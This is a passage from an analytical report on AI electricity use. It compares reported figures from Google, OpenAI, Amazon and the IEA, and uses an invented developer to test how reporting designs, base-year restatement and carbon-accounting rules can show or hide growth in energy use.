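| Developer rents computing from a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |

The treatment of leased data centres matters even for the largest companies. Google counts the electricity its servers use in leased buildings as its own. For 2025, it moved the emissions from cooling and other overheads in some of those buildings to its supply-chain emissions. Microsoft includes both owned and leased data centres under its control. S&P Global (2026) estimates in a second analysis that only about 43% of Microsoft's electricity goes to data centres it owns, so the treatment of leases determines where a large part of its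 electricity appears.

If a developer moves work that uses 5 TWh a year from its own data centres to a cloud company's, its reported electricity use falls by 5 TWh and the cloud company's rises by 5 TWh, but the world's total stays the same. Meta owns most of its data centres, but it has been signing cloud deals to add capacity more quickly in 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Meta's reported total will therefore leave out some of the growth in electricity used for its AI work.

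### Gigawatts and training runs

Some developers that publish no energy total announce their computing capacity in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, and one gigawatt used continuously for a year comes to 8.76 TWh.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Running at full load all year, 1.9 gigawatts of compute would use 16.6 TWh, well over a third of Google's total. Actual use was lower, because capacity grew during the year and servers rarely run at full load.

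Even so, 1.9 gigawatts is far more than the published energy per query would suggest. At 0.3 Wh each, the 2.5 billion AI queries a day of July 2025 need only about 31 megawatts, less than 2% of that total. If the mean query used ten times as much energy as the typical one, the share would still be only about 16%. The rest must go to training, research, business customers, heavier tasks and spare capacity, but OpenAI has not published the proportions.

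Capacity sets an upper limit on energy use, but actual use can be far lower. According to S&P Global (2026), Amazon's self-built data centres could power more than 7.2 gigawatts of computing equipment in early 2026. Including Amazon's average overhead for cooling and power losses, that equipment would use 72 TWh a year at full load and 43 TWh at 60% load. Amazon says it added more than 1.2 gigawatts in the last three months of 2025.

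Contracts are an even weaker guide to energy use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts. That much capacity running constantly would use 263 TWh a year, more than half of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. But the commitments stretch over many years, and the IEA expects that some planned data centres will not be built.

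Energy use can be estimated for individual training runs. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run of Grok 4 used about 310 gigawatt-hours, or 0.31 TWh. That is slightly more than the 0.27 TWh needed to answer 2.5 billion ordinary queries a day for a year at 0.3 Wh each, and it excludes the experiments and failed runs that came first.

### The world total

The IEA's 2026 report estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually in recent years, the fastest efficiency gain in the history of energy that it knows of.

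How much of the 485 TWh do AI-focused data centres use? The IEA's projections allow an estimate. It expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. In slides by Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, an IEA presentation, conventional data centres grow 40% over the same period. If AI-focused sites used *A* in 2025, then

3 × *A* + 1.4 × (485 − *A*) = 950

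which gives an *A* of about 170 TWh, or 35% of the total. The inputs are rounded, so anything from 150 to 195 TWh would fit. On this estimate, AI-focused sites added about 56 TWh in 2025, which is roughly four-fifths of the growth in all data-centre electricity.

If energy per task fell tenfold while total energy use rose by half, the number of tasks must have grown fifteenfold (15 × 0.1 = 1.5). No one counted such an increase, but the IEA reports that the main developers' active users roughly tripled and their revenue rose fivefold. Part of the difference must come from people using AI more often and for heavier work, and part from training, which does not count as a task here. Some of the electricity at AI-focused sites also runs ordinary software.

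The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, so they are now around 175 million tonnes. Airlines emitted more than five times as much in 2024.

### What ordinary questions can account for

The IEA estimates that if people replaced every conventional web search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of today's data-centre consumption. The IEA does not give its inputs, but plausible ones reproduce the result. Ten billion searches a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use 10 GWh a day, or 3.65 TWh a year, which is 0.75% of the 485 TWh that data centres consume. At the 0.3 Wh that several methods now support for a chat answer, the total would be about 1.1 TWh a year.

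Short answers can account for only a little of AI's electricity use, so its other uses are the greater concern. To use 170 TWh a year at 0.3 Wh per answer, AI systems would have to produce about 1.5 trillion answers a day, or nearly 190 for every person on Earth. Kauf similarly argues that data centres use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read.

Heavier uses must account for the gap, and the next table shows estimates for some of them. The energy per unit comes from figures given earlier, except the 1 Wh per search. The quantities are deliberately large guesses.

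| Use | Assumed quantity | Energy per unit | TWh per year | Share of 170 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches done as AI text queries | 10 billion a day | 1 Wh | 3.7 | 2% |
| Six-second videos | 100 million a day | 115 Wh | 4.2 | 2% |
| Long agent tasks | 1 billion a day | 50 Wh | 18.3 | 11% |
| Training runs the size of Grok 4's | 50 a year | 0.31 TWh | 15.5 | 9% |
| **Total** | | | **41.6** | **24%** |

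Three-quarters of the electricity is still unexplained. Some of it probably goes to experiments, AI that ranks posts and advertisements, models that businesses run on rented servers, and idle machines. The guesses could also be too low, since nobody outside the companies knows how many agent tasks run each day. Any of these uses could be several times larger.

The published figures do not show where AI's electricity goes. Google and OpenAI publish median energy per query, which cannot be multiplied by the number of queries to get a total. OpenAI's mean covers a sample from about a quarter of its inference capacity and excludes most training. Company totals include work other than AI, and announced gigawatts measure how much power equipment could use rather than how much it does use. An analyst would need the split between training and inference and the energy used by each kind of task. The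 IEA asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically so that it can improve its forecasts.

### Google's 33-fold fall beside its token count

Google is the one large developer for which both sides of the equation can be roughly filled in for the same twelve months. The energy behind its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. That is a 49-fold rise. If energy per token fell as much as energy per median prompt, then

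total energy = 49 × 1/33 ≈ 1.5 times the earlier level

Energy use rose by half despite a 97% cut in energy intensity. On a natural-log scale, the cut offset 90% of the growth (3.5 of 3.9).

The calculation needs several warnings, the most important of which concerns the unit. Google measured energy per prompt, and a prompt has no fixed number of tokens. If the average prompt came to involve *k* times as many tokens over the year, energy per token fell by 33 × *k*, and the result becomes

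total energy = 1.5/*k* times the earlier level

If tokens per prompt had doubled, total energy would have fallen by a quarter, and if they had halved, it would have tripled. Reasoning models and longer documents make a rise in tokens per prompt likely, and a rise of only 50% would have left total energy unchanged.

The two figures also cover different products. Pichai's count includes tokens processed in all Google's products and those that outside developers pay for, while the 33-fold fall applies only to text prompts in the Gemini app. An AI summary in Google Search may use a smaller model whose energy per token started low and had less room to fall. Reading a token also takes much less energy than writing one, so a shift towards long inputs would raise the token count faster than the energy use. The 33-fold fall is for the median prompt, which is a poor guide to the heaviest prompts. Neither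 figure includes training.

If the average prompt had 500 tokens in both years, the token counts would imply about 1.9 TWh a year at the May 2024 rate and 2.8 TWh at the May 2025 rate. Google's data centres used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, so on these assumptions text generation would account for less than a tenth of the increase. It could account for much more if the mean prompt used several times as much energy as the median one. Google's electricity total sets the only firm limit, because the energy used for text generation cannot have grown by more than the whole increase plus whatever Google saved elsewhere.

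Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion in October, 2.7 times the May figure. Total energy use would have stayed level from May to October only if energy per token had fallen 63%. In February 2026, Google said that customers using its models directly through its programming interface were processing more than 10 billion tokens a minute. That alone is about 430 trillion a month, nearly as many as all Google's products processed in May 2025.

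There is no later figure for energy per prompt to compare with these token counts. In its 2026 environmental material, Google still used the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025, noting that the result may change as it adds new models and people use chatbots differently. Readers therefore have an energy-per-prompt figure from one month, and token counts have nearly tripled since then.

### The rebound effect

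The rebound effect is the extra use that greater efficiency brings. Economists measure it as the share of the expected saving that it cancels. Suppose energy per answer halves, which would cut energy use by 50% if people asked the same number of questions. If they ask 40% more, energy use falls only 30%, because 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. The extra questions cancel 20 of the 50 percentage points, a rebound of 40%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, greater efficiency increases total energy use. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

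Its size depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Let *e* be the price elasticity, the strength of that response, and suppose the price of AI falls in proportion to its energy use. Then

total energy ratio = (intensity ratio)^(1 − *e*)

| Price elasticity *e* | Use after a tenfold fall in energy per task | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Down 68% |
| 1.0 | 10 times | Unchanged |
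| 1.18 | 15 times | Up 50% |

The last row matches the IEA's figures for AI-focused data centres in 2025, but it does not establish that the elasticity of demand for AI is 1.18. The formula attributes every new task to the fall in energy per task, but people also use AI more because the models have improved, developers offer them free and employers have bought them. Electricity is also only part of the cost of an answer, so prices need not fall in step with energy use.

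There is a good deal of evidence for a rebound in AI, but it is circumstantial. Use has grown enormously during a period of steep efficiency gains. The new uses would have been far too expensive at older levels of efficiency. An agent task that now takes 50 Wh, for example, would have used perhaps ten times as much a year earlier. The IEA says better capabilities are opening up new and often far more energy-intensive uses, and Kauf states that the industry's investment plans make sense only if such uses, including AI agents, grow very quickly.

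No study has isolated the effect of price on use, for example by comparing how much similar customers use a model before and after a price cut when nothing else about the model has changed. Developers have the data to do this.

Scarce chips and power connections are another reason to expect a large rebound, one that has little to do with price. When they are scarce, developers run their equipment as hard as they can, so capacity determines energy use. If a new technique halves the energy per answer, the same machines serve twice as many answers and electricity use barely changes. Friar wrote that OpenAI's revenue follows its available compute, and Meta's finance chief described its 2026 cloud deals as a way to relieve capacity constraints. Under such conditions, total energy use falls only if demand runs out.

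Brandt writes that efficiency and clean energy avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that Google's footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. That estimate assumes Google would have done the same amount of work with less efficient machines and without the clean power. But Google would then have needed far more electricity, at far higher cost, and could hardly have offered as much AI. The savings per task are real, but the 58 million tonnes overstates how much higher Google's total would otherwise have been.

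### The 2010s, when efficiency kept up

Efficiency gains have nearly held data-centre energy use level before. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues found that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over those eight years, compute instances, their measure of the work done, grew 6.5-fold, while energy per instance fell about 20% a year.

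The savings came from more efficient servers and storage, and from running many customers' programs on one machine instead of leaving each on its own half-idle server. Companies also moved their work from small server rooms to large data centres that waste much less electricity on cooling. Some of these gains, such as those from closing a server room, can happen only once.

The IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 is more than twice the 2018 estimate. The two figures come from different researchers and may not cover the same things, but no plausible difference in coverage would explain the gap between growth of 17% a year and the 0.7% a year of the 2010s. The table compares the three cases in this section, using the logarithmic method from the airline comparison.

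| Case | Activity | Energy per unit | Total energy | Share of growth offset by efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2010–2018 | 6.5 times | −84% | +6% | 97% |
| Google's tokens, May 2024–May 2025 | 49 times | −97% | +50% | 90% |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 15 times (implied) | −90% | +50% | 85% |

Only the first case has measurements of all three quantities. In the other two, activity or intensity is inferred, with the weaknesses already described. Still, energy per AI task fell more in a single year than energy per compute instance did in eight, and total energy grew much faster. Efficiency gains also offset a far larger share of growth in AI than in aviation, where the share was between 30% and 56%. But airlines' emissions rose more slowly, because air traffic takes decades to grow as much as AI use did in a year.

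### Power usage effectiveness

Data-centre operators favoured power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure of a building's energy overhead, long before anyone published energy per query. PUE has improved through periods of both slow and fast growth. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, the average fell from about 2.5 in 2007 to about 1.65 in 2013. It has improved only slowly since, and Brandt gives the 2025 average as 1.54. Google's figure fell from about 1.2 in 2008 to 1.12 by 2013 and is now 1.09. Amazon reports 1.14.

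PUE is a good measure of how much electricity a building adds to its computers' own use. Google says its data centres use 83% less overhead energy than the average, or 0.09 kWh for each kWh the computers use, compared with 0.54. That means they use 29% less electricity in total for the same computing. Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, so they saved about 17 TWh that year compared with the average operator, which is more than Microsoft's owned data centres use.

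The ratio can hardly fall any further, however. Of those 42 TWh, the computers used about 38.5 and the overhead about 3.5. If Google had cut its overhead to nothing, reaching the theoretical limit of 1.0, it would have saved less than a third of that year's increase in electricity use. Its PUE was also 1.09 in 2024, when its data centres used about 30 TWh, so PUE alone does not show the increase.

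PUE can get worse even when energy use falls. If a data centre's computers use 100 MWh a day and its cooling and other overheads use 9, its PUE is 1.09. Suppose new chips do the same work with 60 MWh and the overhead falls to 6. Total electricity drops 39%, from 109 to 66 MWh, but PUE rises to 1.10. Conversely, if the owner adds more power-hungry machines and the overhead grows by a slightly smaller percentage than their electricity use, PUE improves while total electricity rises.

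## Which reporting designs show growth: six tested on one example

The example uses an invented developer because outsiders never see the full accounts behind a real developer's published figures, so they cannot test its reporting properly. The invented developer runs a chatbot and an agent for longer jobs, and also trains models. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a billion watt-hours.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
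|---|---|---|
| Chat queries per day | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Energy per chat query | 0.30 Wh | 0.15 Wh |
| Agent tasks per day | 10 million | 60 million |
| Energy per agent task | 30 Wh | 15 Wh |
| Chat energy for the year | 109.5 GWh | 109.5 GWh |
| Agent energy for the year | 109.5 GWh | 328.5 GWh |
| Training energy for the year | 100 GWh | 200 GWh |
| **Total** | **319 GWh** | **638 GWh** |

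Chat and agents both became twice as efficient, but total energy use doubled. The number of chat queries doubled, so chat used the same amount of energy as before. The number of agent tasks grew sixfold, so agents used three times as much. Agents account for 69% of the increase in the total and training for the other 31%.

The example's growth in agent tasks is steep but plausible, since Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in half a year. Its 100-to-1 ratio between the energy use of an agent task and a chat query may be low. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 150 Wh for a task delegated to a coding agent, about 440 times as much. The agent estimate comes from a single source and ranges from 60 to 290 Wh.

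### 1. The median per query

The developer accurately announces that its median query used 0.15 Wh in Year 2, down 50%. Chat queries make up 99% of all queries in Year 1 and 97% in Year 2, so the median is the energy of a chat query, and agent tasks have no effect on it. Most readers would conclude that the developer's energy use is falling, or at least under control.

Also reporting the number of queries would not correct that impression. Multiplying the median by the year's queries gives 111 GWh for Year 1 and 113 GWh for Year 2, a rise of 2%. The queries' actual energy use doubled from 219 to 438 GWh, so the estimate falls from half of the true figure to a quarter. Garland and Heneghan found the same widening gap in their model of a university. Multiplying the median by the number of model calls, including calls the user never sees, gives 33% of the electricity at today's usage, 24% when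 the university supports AI use more actively, and 14.5% in the 2030 scenario.

The developer can also lower the median without improving anything. It could start counting the automatic suggestions that appear while a programmer types. Once these outnumber the other queries, the median becomes the energy of a suggestion.

### 2. The mean per query

Mean energy per query falls 2%, from 0.594 to 0.583 Wh. A reader would conclude that little had changed, although each service had halved its energy per request and the total energy used by queries had doubled. Agent tasks rose from 1% to 3% of queries, which almost offset the efficiency gain. On a logarithmic scale, the change in mix adds 0.67 to the mean and efficiency subtracts 0.69.

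The effects nearly cancel here because of the numbers chosen. If an agent task used 440 times as much energy as a chat query, as in Bahi's database, the mean would rise 29%, from 1.60 to 2.07 Wh, even though both services had become twice as efficient.

Multiplying the mean energy per query by the number of queries gives their total energy, unlike multiplying the median. This works only for the queries the mean came from. Garland and Heneghan also tested a mean from a general mix of requests. The resulting estimate covers 89% of the university's electricity at today's usage but only 39% in the 2030 scenario, because agents make most of the calls and each call involves more text. A mean from one year or group of customers may therefore not be accurate for another.

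### 3. The total alone

The total rises from 319 to 638 GWh, which shows the growth but not the efficiency gain. Suppose a rival's total rises by the same amount because it doubles its chat queries, agent tasks and training, while still using 0.30 Wh per chat query and 30 Wh per agent task. The two companies publish identical totals, although the first did four times as much work for its users as the year before (weighting each service by its energy use in Year 1) and the rival did twice as much.

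This matters for forecasting total energy use. If the rival could adopt the first company's methods, it could still make a large saving. The first company has already made that saving, and its total still doubled.

A company can change its reported total energy use by changing what it counts as its own, but not by redefining a query, because the total doesn't depend on how queries are counted.

### 4. A total and a mean with different boundaries

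Publishing both total energy use and mean energy per query works only if the two figures cover the same activities. Suppose the developer publishes a total of 319 GWh, which includes training, and a mean of 0.594 Wh per query, which does not. A reader who divides the total by the mean gets 537 billion queries for Year 1, which is 46% higher than the true number, 369 billion.

In Year 2 the same division again gives a result 46% too high, so the reader gets the growth in queries right, but only because training happens to take 31% of the total in both years. If the developer had used 400 GWh for training in Year 2, the total would have been 838 GWh, the division would have overstated the number of queries by 91%, and queries would have seemed to grow 2.7-fold when they only doubled.

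Pairing the total with a median is worse. A reader who divided the total by the median would get 1.06 trillion queries for Year 1 and 4.25 trillion for Year 2, a fourfold rise. Real figures give even less plausible results. Google used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, and dividing that by its 0.24 Wh per median Gemini prompt gives about 500 billion prompts a day, or 60 for every person on Earth. The result is so high because the total covers far more than Gemini.

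Training is only one source of mismatch. If the invented developer's mean covered only accelerators, and accelerators used 58% of the energy behind a query, as they do at Google, dividing the total by that mean would overstate the number of queries 2.5-fold. Many published figures have similar gaps. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that give an energy value, 127 count the accelerators, but only one fully counts idle machines.

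Garland and Heneghan list what a provider should state beside any per-query figure:

- what counts as one request, and how much text goes in and comes out
- whether the figure is a mean, a median or another percentile
- the type of model and hardware, and how busy the machines are
- which equipment and building energy it includes, with the PUE and any reserve capacity
- the place and period behind any carbon factor

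These details would make developers' ratios comparable, and they would have shown readers why they shouldn't divide 319 GWh by 0.594 Wh. But the list includes no volumes and no total, so a developer could supply every item without disclosing its growth.

### 5. Total, activity and intensity for each use

In this design, the developer publishes the number of requests and the energy per request for each service, states its training energy separately, and shows that the parts add up to its total energy use.

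| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 365 billion × 0.30 Wh = 109.5 GWh | 730 billion × 0.15 Wh = 109.5 GWh |
| Agent tasks | 3.65 billion × 30 Wh = 109.5 GWh | 21.9 billion × 15 Wh = 328.5 GWh |
| Training | 100 GWh | 200 GWh |
| Not assigned to any use | 0 GWh | 0 GWh |
| **Total from electricity meters** | **319 GWh** | **638 GWh** |

The table shows that both services became more efficient, chat's energy use stayed flat, and agents and training caused the growth. Readers can also use it to make calculations that the developer did not. At Year 1 efficiency, Year 2's requests would have used 876 GWh. They used 438 GWh, so the efficiency gains saved 438 GWh if demand would have been the same without them.

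The line for unassigned energy is the difference between the company's total and the sum of the listed uses. A real company would never report zero there, since some machines serve several products and some experiments belong to none. Changes in this line matter most. If it rose from 5% of the total to 40% in a year, the share of energy covered by the per-use figures would fall from 95% to 60%.

Even with this design, a developer can lower its reported averages by moving queries between categories. Suppose 20 million of the two billion daily chat queries in Year 2 are long research questions that use 5 Wh each, and the developer moves them into the agent category. Chat's average falls by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10 Wh, because its most energy-intensive queries are gone. The agent average also falls, from 15 to 12.5 Wh, because the added queries use less energy than the average agent task.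 Both services look more efficient, although the computing is unchanged and the total is still 638 GWh. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

### 6. An index against a fixed base year

A developer that wants to keep its volumes secret can set Year 1 to 100 and publish Year 2 as 200. CORSIA's growth factor resembles this design because ICAO calculates it from emissions above a fixed baseline.

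The index shows growth as clearly as the total does, without revealing the number of queries or the energy they used. It also hides each developer's size, which can mislead readers. A start-up that goes from 1 to 2 GWh and a giant that goes from 20 to 40 TWh both report 200. Ranking developers by index could put a tiny newcomer at the top.

An index is also an unreliable way to keep totals confidential, because anyone who learns the actual total for one year, from a court filing or a power contract, can use the index to calculate the total for every other year. This does not harm readers.

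### Five ways to flatter the figures

The next table applies five changes to the invented developer. None of them alters the energy it causes data centres to use.

| Change | Figure it affects | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every model call as a query | Mean per query | −2% | −37% |
| Moving agent tasks to a supplier and leaving them out | Total | +100% | −3% |
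| Dropping agent tasks from the average | Mean per query | −2% | −75% |
| Resetting the base year to Year 2 | Growth reported in Year 3 | +150% | +25% |
| Switching the carbon accounting method | Emissions | +100% | −50% |

The first change is to what counts as a "query", a loosely defined term. Suppose each agent task makes 20 calls to the model, and the developer counts tasks in Year 1 but calls in Year 2. The 60 million daily tasks become 1.2 billion queries, and the mean falls to 0.375 Wh. The developer need not intend to mislead. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week, and engineers could reasonably disagree about how many tasks that is.

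The developer can close this gap by defining a query as one user request and everything it sets off, and keeping that definition fixed. If the developer must change the definition, it should calculate at least one year's figures under both versions. Readers would then see that the drop in the mean from 0.583 Wh to 0.375 Wh comes only from the change in counting. Requests that no user makes, such as automatic suggestions, need their own category.

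Moving work to a supplier has the largest effect of the five. If the developer rents servers for its agent tasks in Year 2 and counts only electricity used in its own buildings, its reported total is 309.5 GWh, 3% below Year 1. A company may also rent servers for ordinary business reasons.

One possible remedy is to recalculate Year 1 as if the supplier had always run the agent tasks. That gives 209.5 GWh for Year 1 and growth of 48%. This is better than a fall of 3% but still less than half the true growth, because the recalculation removes the fastest-growing part of the business from both years. The complete remedy is to count all the energy used for a company's work, whoever owns the machines. Chun and colleagues at OpenAI show that a tenant can get at least some of the data from its cloud providers.

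**Dropping a heavy product** lowers the mean without any change to the data centres. If the developer publishes a mean for chat only, the figure falls from 0.594 to 0.15 Wh. The new figure would be accurate if labelled "chat only", but a headline comparing it with last year's would be inaccurate. A developer can also leave heavy products out from the start with no bad intent, as Elsworth and colleagues did by measuring only text prompts.

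The Greenhouse Gas Protocol requires companies to disclose any sources, facilities or operations they exclude, according to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's summary. For a per-query figure, readers also need to know how much energy the exclusions use, which the reconciliation line shows. If the invented developer dropped agent tasks from its table but kept the metered total, 328.5 GWh would appear as unassigned, more than half of the developer's total energy use.

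Resetting the base year can hide earlier growth in any figure that a company compares with the past. Suppose the total grows another 25% in Year 3, to about 798 GWh, which is 150% above Year 1. If the developer makes Year 2 its new base, it reports only the 25% and leaves out the earlier doubling. A developer that needs a new base year can link the two series by multiplying them, and it should keep publishing the result. With Year 1 set at 100, the linked figure for Year 3 is 200 × 1.25 = 250.

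The last change affects only emissions. Suppose the grid average is 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and the developer has clean-power contracts for 75% of its electricity in both years. Its emissions double under either method, from 127,600 to 255,200 tonnes by the location-based method and from 31,900 to 63,800 tonnes by the market-based method. But if the developer reports Year 1 by the location-based method and Year 2 by the market-based method, it can claim that its emissions halved, from 127,600 to 63,800 tonnes.

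Companies can prevent this by reporting both methods every year, or by publishing electricity use, which doesn't depend on the carbon accounting method. The issue will soon affect honest companies too, because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol is rewriting its rules for emissions from purchased electricity. According to Trellis, its working group had more than 1,100 comments to reconcile. When the new rules take effect, some companies' reported emissions will jump or drop for reasons unrelated to their power use, so readers will need earlier years recalculated under the new rules.

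### Restating the base year

Most of these remedies depend on restatement, which means recalculating an earlier year's figures to match the present year's boundary and methods. The central rule for this in carbon accounting is that growth never justifies a restatement. Climate Leaders' *Design Principles*, archived guidance from a U.S. government programme for companies, rules out recalculating the base year for organic growth or decline, meaning changes in the amount of work a company does. An increase in queries counts as organic growth. But buying or selling a business, outsourcing work or correcting an error can all require restatement.

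GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12* (2026), a set of draft slides from the group revising that standard, illustrates the effect of restatement with a company that emits 1,000 tonnes in its base year. The company's business then grows 10% while its emissions intensity falls 20%, which brings emissions to 880 tonnes. In the same year, it adopts better data, which lowers the calculated figure by 5%, and sells a subsidiary that emits 200 tonnes. It reports 636 tonnes for the year.

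Against the original base year, the company would seem to have cut its emissions by 36%. The fair comparison applies the same two changes to the base year, which lowers its total to 750 tonnes and the cut to 15%. The slides ask members whether such a report tells readers enough. It doesn't tell them enough about growth, because the two totals, 750 and 636 tonnes, don't show the 10% growth. Restating the base year makes the totals comparable, but readers still need activity figures to separate the effects of growth and efficiency.

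Details of the rules matter more for a company that doubles in a year than for one that grows 3%.

**Thresholds.** Companies restate only for changes above a threshold, and most of the subgroup favoured 5% for direct emissions and purchased electricity. A developer that moved 4% of its energy use to suppliers every year for five years would reduce its own total by 18% without exceeding that threshold in any year. Members of the full group voted 35 to 10 to add up different kinds of change when applying the threshold, and some asked for clearer rules on small changes spread over several years.

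**New products.** According to the University of Waterloo's *Base Year and Base Year Emissions*, a company does not adjust its base year when it outsources an operation that did not exist in that year. This is sound, because the base year contains nothing to remove. But if the invented AI developer launched a video generator in Year 2 and moved it to a supplier in Year 3, its total would fall with no matching change to its base year. The only fix is to count the supplier's energy. The same rules waive restatement for outsourcing when the company still reports the supplier's emissions, since nothing has then left the accounts.

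The Exponential Roadmap Initiative notes that a company must apply its policy for restating base-year emissions in the same way to changes that raise emissions and changes that lower them. Otherwise it could raise its base-year figure after buying a business but leave the figure unchanged after selling one, and its progress would look better both times.

**Timing.** Suppose the invented developer buys a rival halfway through Year 2, and the rival uses a steady 100 GWh a year. The current standard recommends adding the rival's full year to both years, which gives 419 and 738 GWh and growth of 76%. It also allows the developer to start by adding only the half-year after the purchase to both years, which gives 369 and 688 GWh and growth of 86%. Either is defensible, so the developer should say which it used. If it restated nothing and added the full 100 GWh to Year 2 alone, growth would appear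 to be 131%. It must restate query counts along with energy, or its energy per query will divide energy by queries counted within a different boundary. Energy per dollar of revenue already has this problem, because financial accounts are not restated for purchases and sales.

The standard now allows a rolling base year, which moves forward at intervals, but the full group voted 41 to 2 to abolish it. The case for abolishing it is strong in a fast-growing industry, because every move erases some of the growth. Members also voted 46 to 2 to keep the option of averaging several years into one base. Averaging smooths out unusual years, which suits a steel mill or an airline. For the invented developer, averaging Years 1 and 2 gives a base of 478.5 GWh and lowers Year 2's index from 200 to 133. A developer growing at a similar pace should use a single year as its base.

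Publishing old and restated values side by side guards against several of these problems. The GHG Protocol slides include a vote on requiring this, following a rule the organisation adopted in 2025 for land-use emissions. In an earlier poll, 31 of 50 members supported recommending that companies also show their original figures. Opponents said that two series might confuse readers and that the original numbers are available in old reports. The second objection is weak for ordinary readers, who are unlikely to look up a three-year-old report to check whether the base year has moved.

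### The six designs compared

| Design | Year 2 result | Shows growth? | Shows efficiency? | What can still distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median per query | −50% | No | For typical queries only | Counting tiny automatic requests |
| Mean per query | −2% | No | No, the mix hides it | Redefining the query, dropping a heavy product, moving work to a supplier |
| Total alone | +100% | Yes | No | Moving work to a supplier, dropping a product, resetting the base year |
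| Total and mean, different boundaries | +100% and −2% | Yes, in the total | No | Everything that distorts either figure, plus false query counts |
| Total, activity and intensity for each use, one boundary | +100%, with causes | Yes | Yes | Moving requests between categories, leaving out suppliers |
| Index against a fixed base year | 100 to 200 | Yes, but not size | No | Resetting the base year, leaving out suppliers |

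If the developer reports emissions instead of energy, a change of accounting method can distort all six.

The smallest set of figures that shows growth is two totals, one for the current year and one for a fixed base year, both including energy used at suppliers. In this example, they are 638 and 319 GWh. A developer that will not publish its size can report an index instead.

A developer needs five figures a year to explain the growth in its energy use: the number of chat queries, the number of agent tasks, and the energy used for chat, agents and training. Readers can calculate the total, the energy per query and the energy per task from these. Each additional service requires two more figures.

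A developer that refuses to publish query volumes could show growth nearly as well with three index numbers. In the example, total energy use rises from 100 to 200, energy used by queries also rises from 100 to 200, and energy per query, calculated with the Year 1 mix of uses, falls from 100 to 50. Readers can divide the query energy index by the per-query index, 200 by 50, to find that the amount of work quadrupled, while the per-query index shows that each unit of work needed half the energy.

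## What current rules require: totals, ratios or both

None of the main reporting rules requires an AI developer to publish all three of its total energy use, number of queries and energy per query for the same period and reporting boundary. Rules for companies mostly produce totals for the whole business. The European Union (EU) collects energy figures from individual data centres but publishes only aggregates. Under its AI Act, regulators can obtain the amount of energy used to train a model, but not the total used to answer users' queries. Voluntary standards for software and AI produce ratios but no totals.

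### Company totals and the three scopes

Most rules on company emissions reporting build on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, including those of suppliers and customers (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). An airline's jet fuel falls under Scope 1, even if the airline leases the aircraft. An AI developer's electricity falls under Scope 2 if it runs its own data centres, and usually under Scope 3 if it rents computing from a cloud company.

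The Protocol's Corporate Standard requires companies to report separate totals for Scopes 1 and 2, a base year and their emissions since then. Scope 3 and ratios are optional. Guidance from 2015 also requires companies with access to clean-power contracts to calculate Scope 2 by both the market-based and the location-based method. For AI companies, location-based totals can show growth that market-based totals do not, as they do for Google. The Protocol does not require companies to report how much electricity they use.

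British law requires both a total and a ratio. Under the Streamlined Energy and Carbon Reporting rules, in force since April 2019, quoted companies must state their worldwide energy use and their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in the annual directors' report, next to the previous year's figures. They must also give at least one ratio of emissions to a quantifiable business factor of their choice. An airline can use passenger-kilometres, and an AI developer can use queries, revenue or the number of staff.

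Suppose the invented developer from the previous section were listed in London, and its revenue tripled from £1 billion to £3 billion while its electricity use doubled. If the grid emitted 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the developer's emissions per million pounds of revenue would fall by a third, from 128 to 85 tonnes. The same report would show total emissions rising from 127,600 to 255,200 tonnes, so readers would not mistake the lower ratio for a fall in emissions.

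A developer that reported both its total emissions and its emissions per query would let readers calculate its number of queries. A developer that wanted to keep that number secret would instead report emissions per unit of revenue, since its revenue is already in its accounts.

Large unquoted companies report only the energy they use in the United Kingdom. A London subsidiary of an American AI developer would report the energy used by its offices and any British servers it runs, but not by the servers abroad that process British users' queries.

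The Global Reporting Initiative's (GRI) voluntary standards for sustainability reports also cover both totals and ratios. GRI 302 has separate disclosures for total energy use and energy intensity, and GRI 305 does the same for emissions. A company must name the denominator of its energy ratio and state whether the ratio covers energy used inside the organisation, outside it or both, which helps readers avoid dividing figures with different boundaries. But a company that reports only "with reference to" the GRI standards can choose which disclosures to report. From January 2027, GRI 102 and GRI 103 replace GRI 302 and the greenhouse-gas disclosures in GRI 305.

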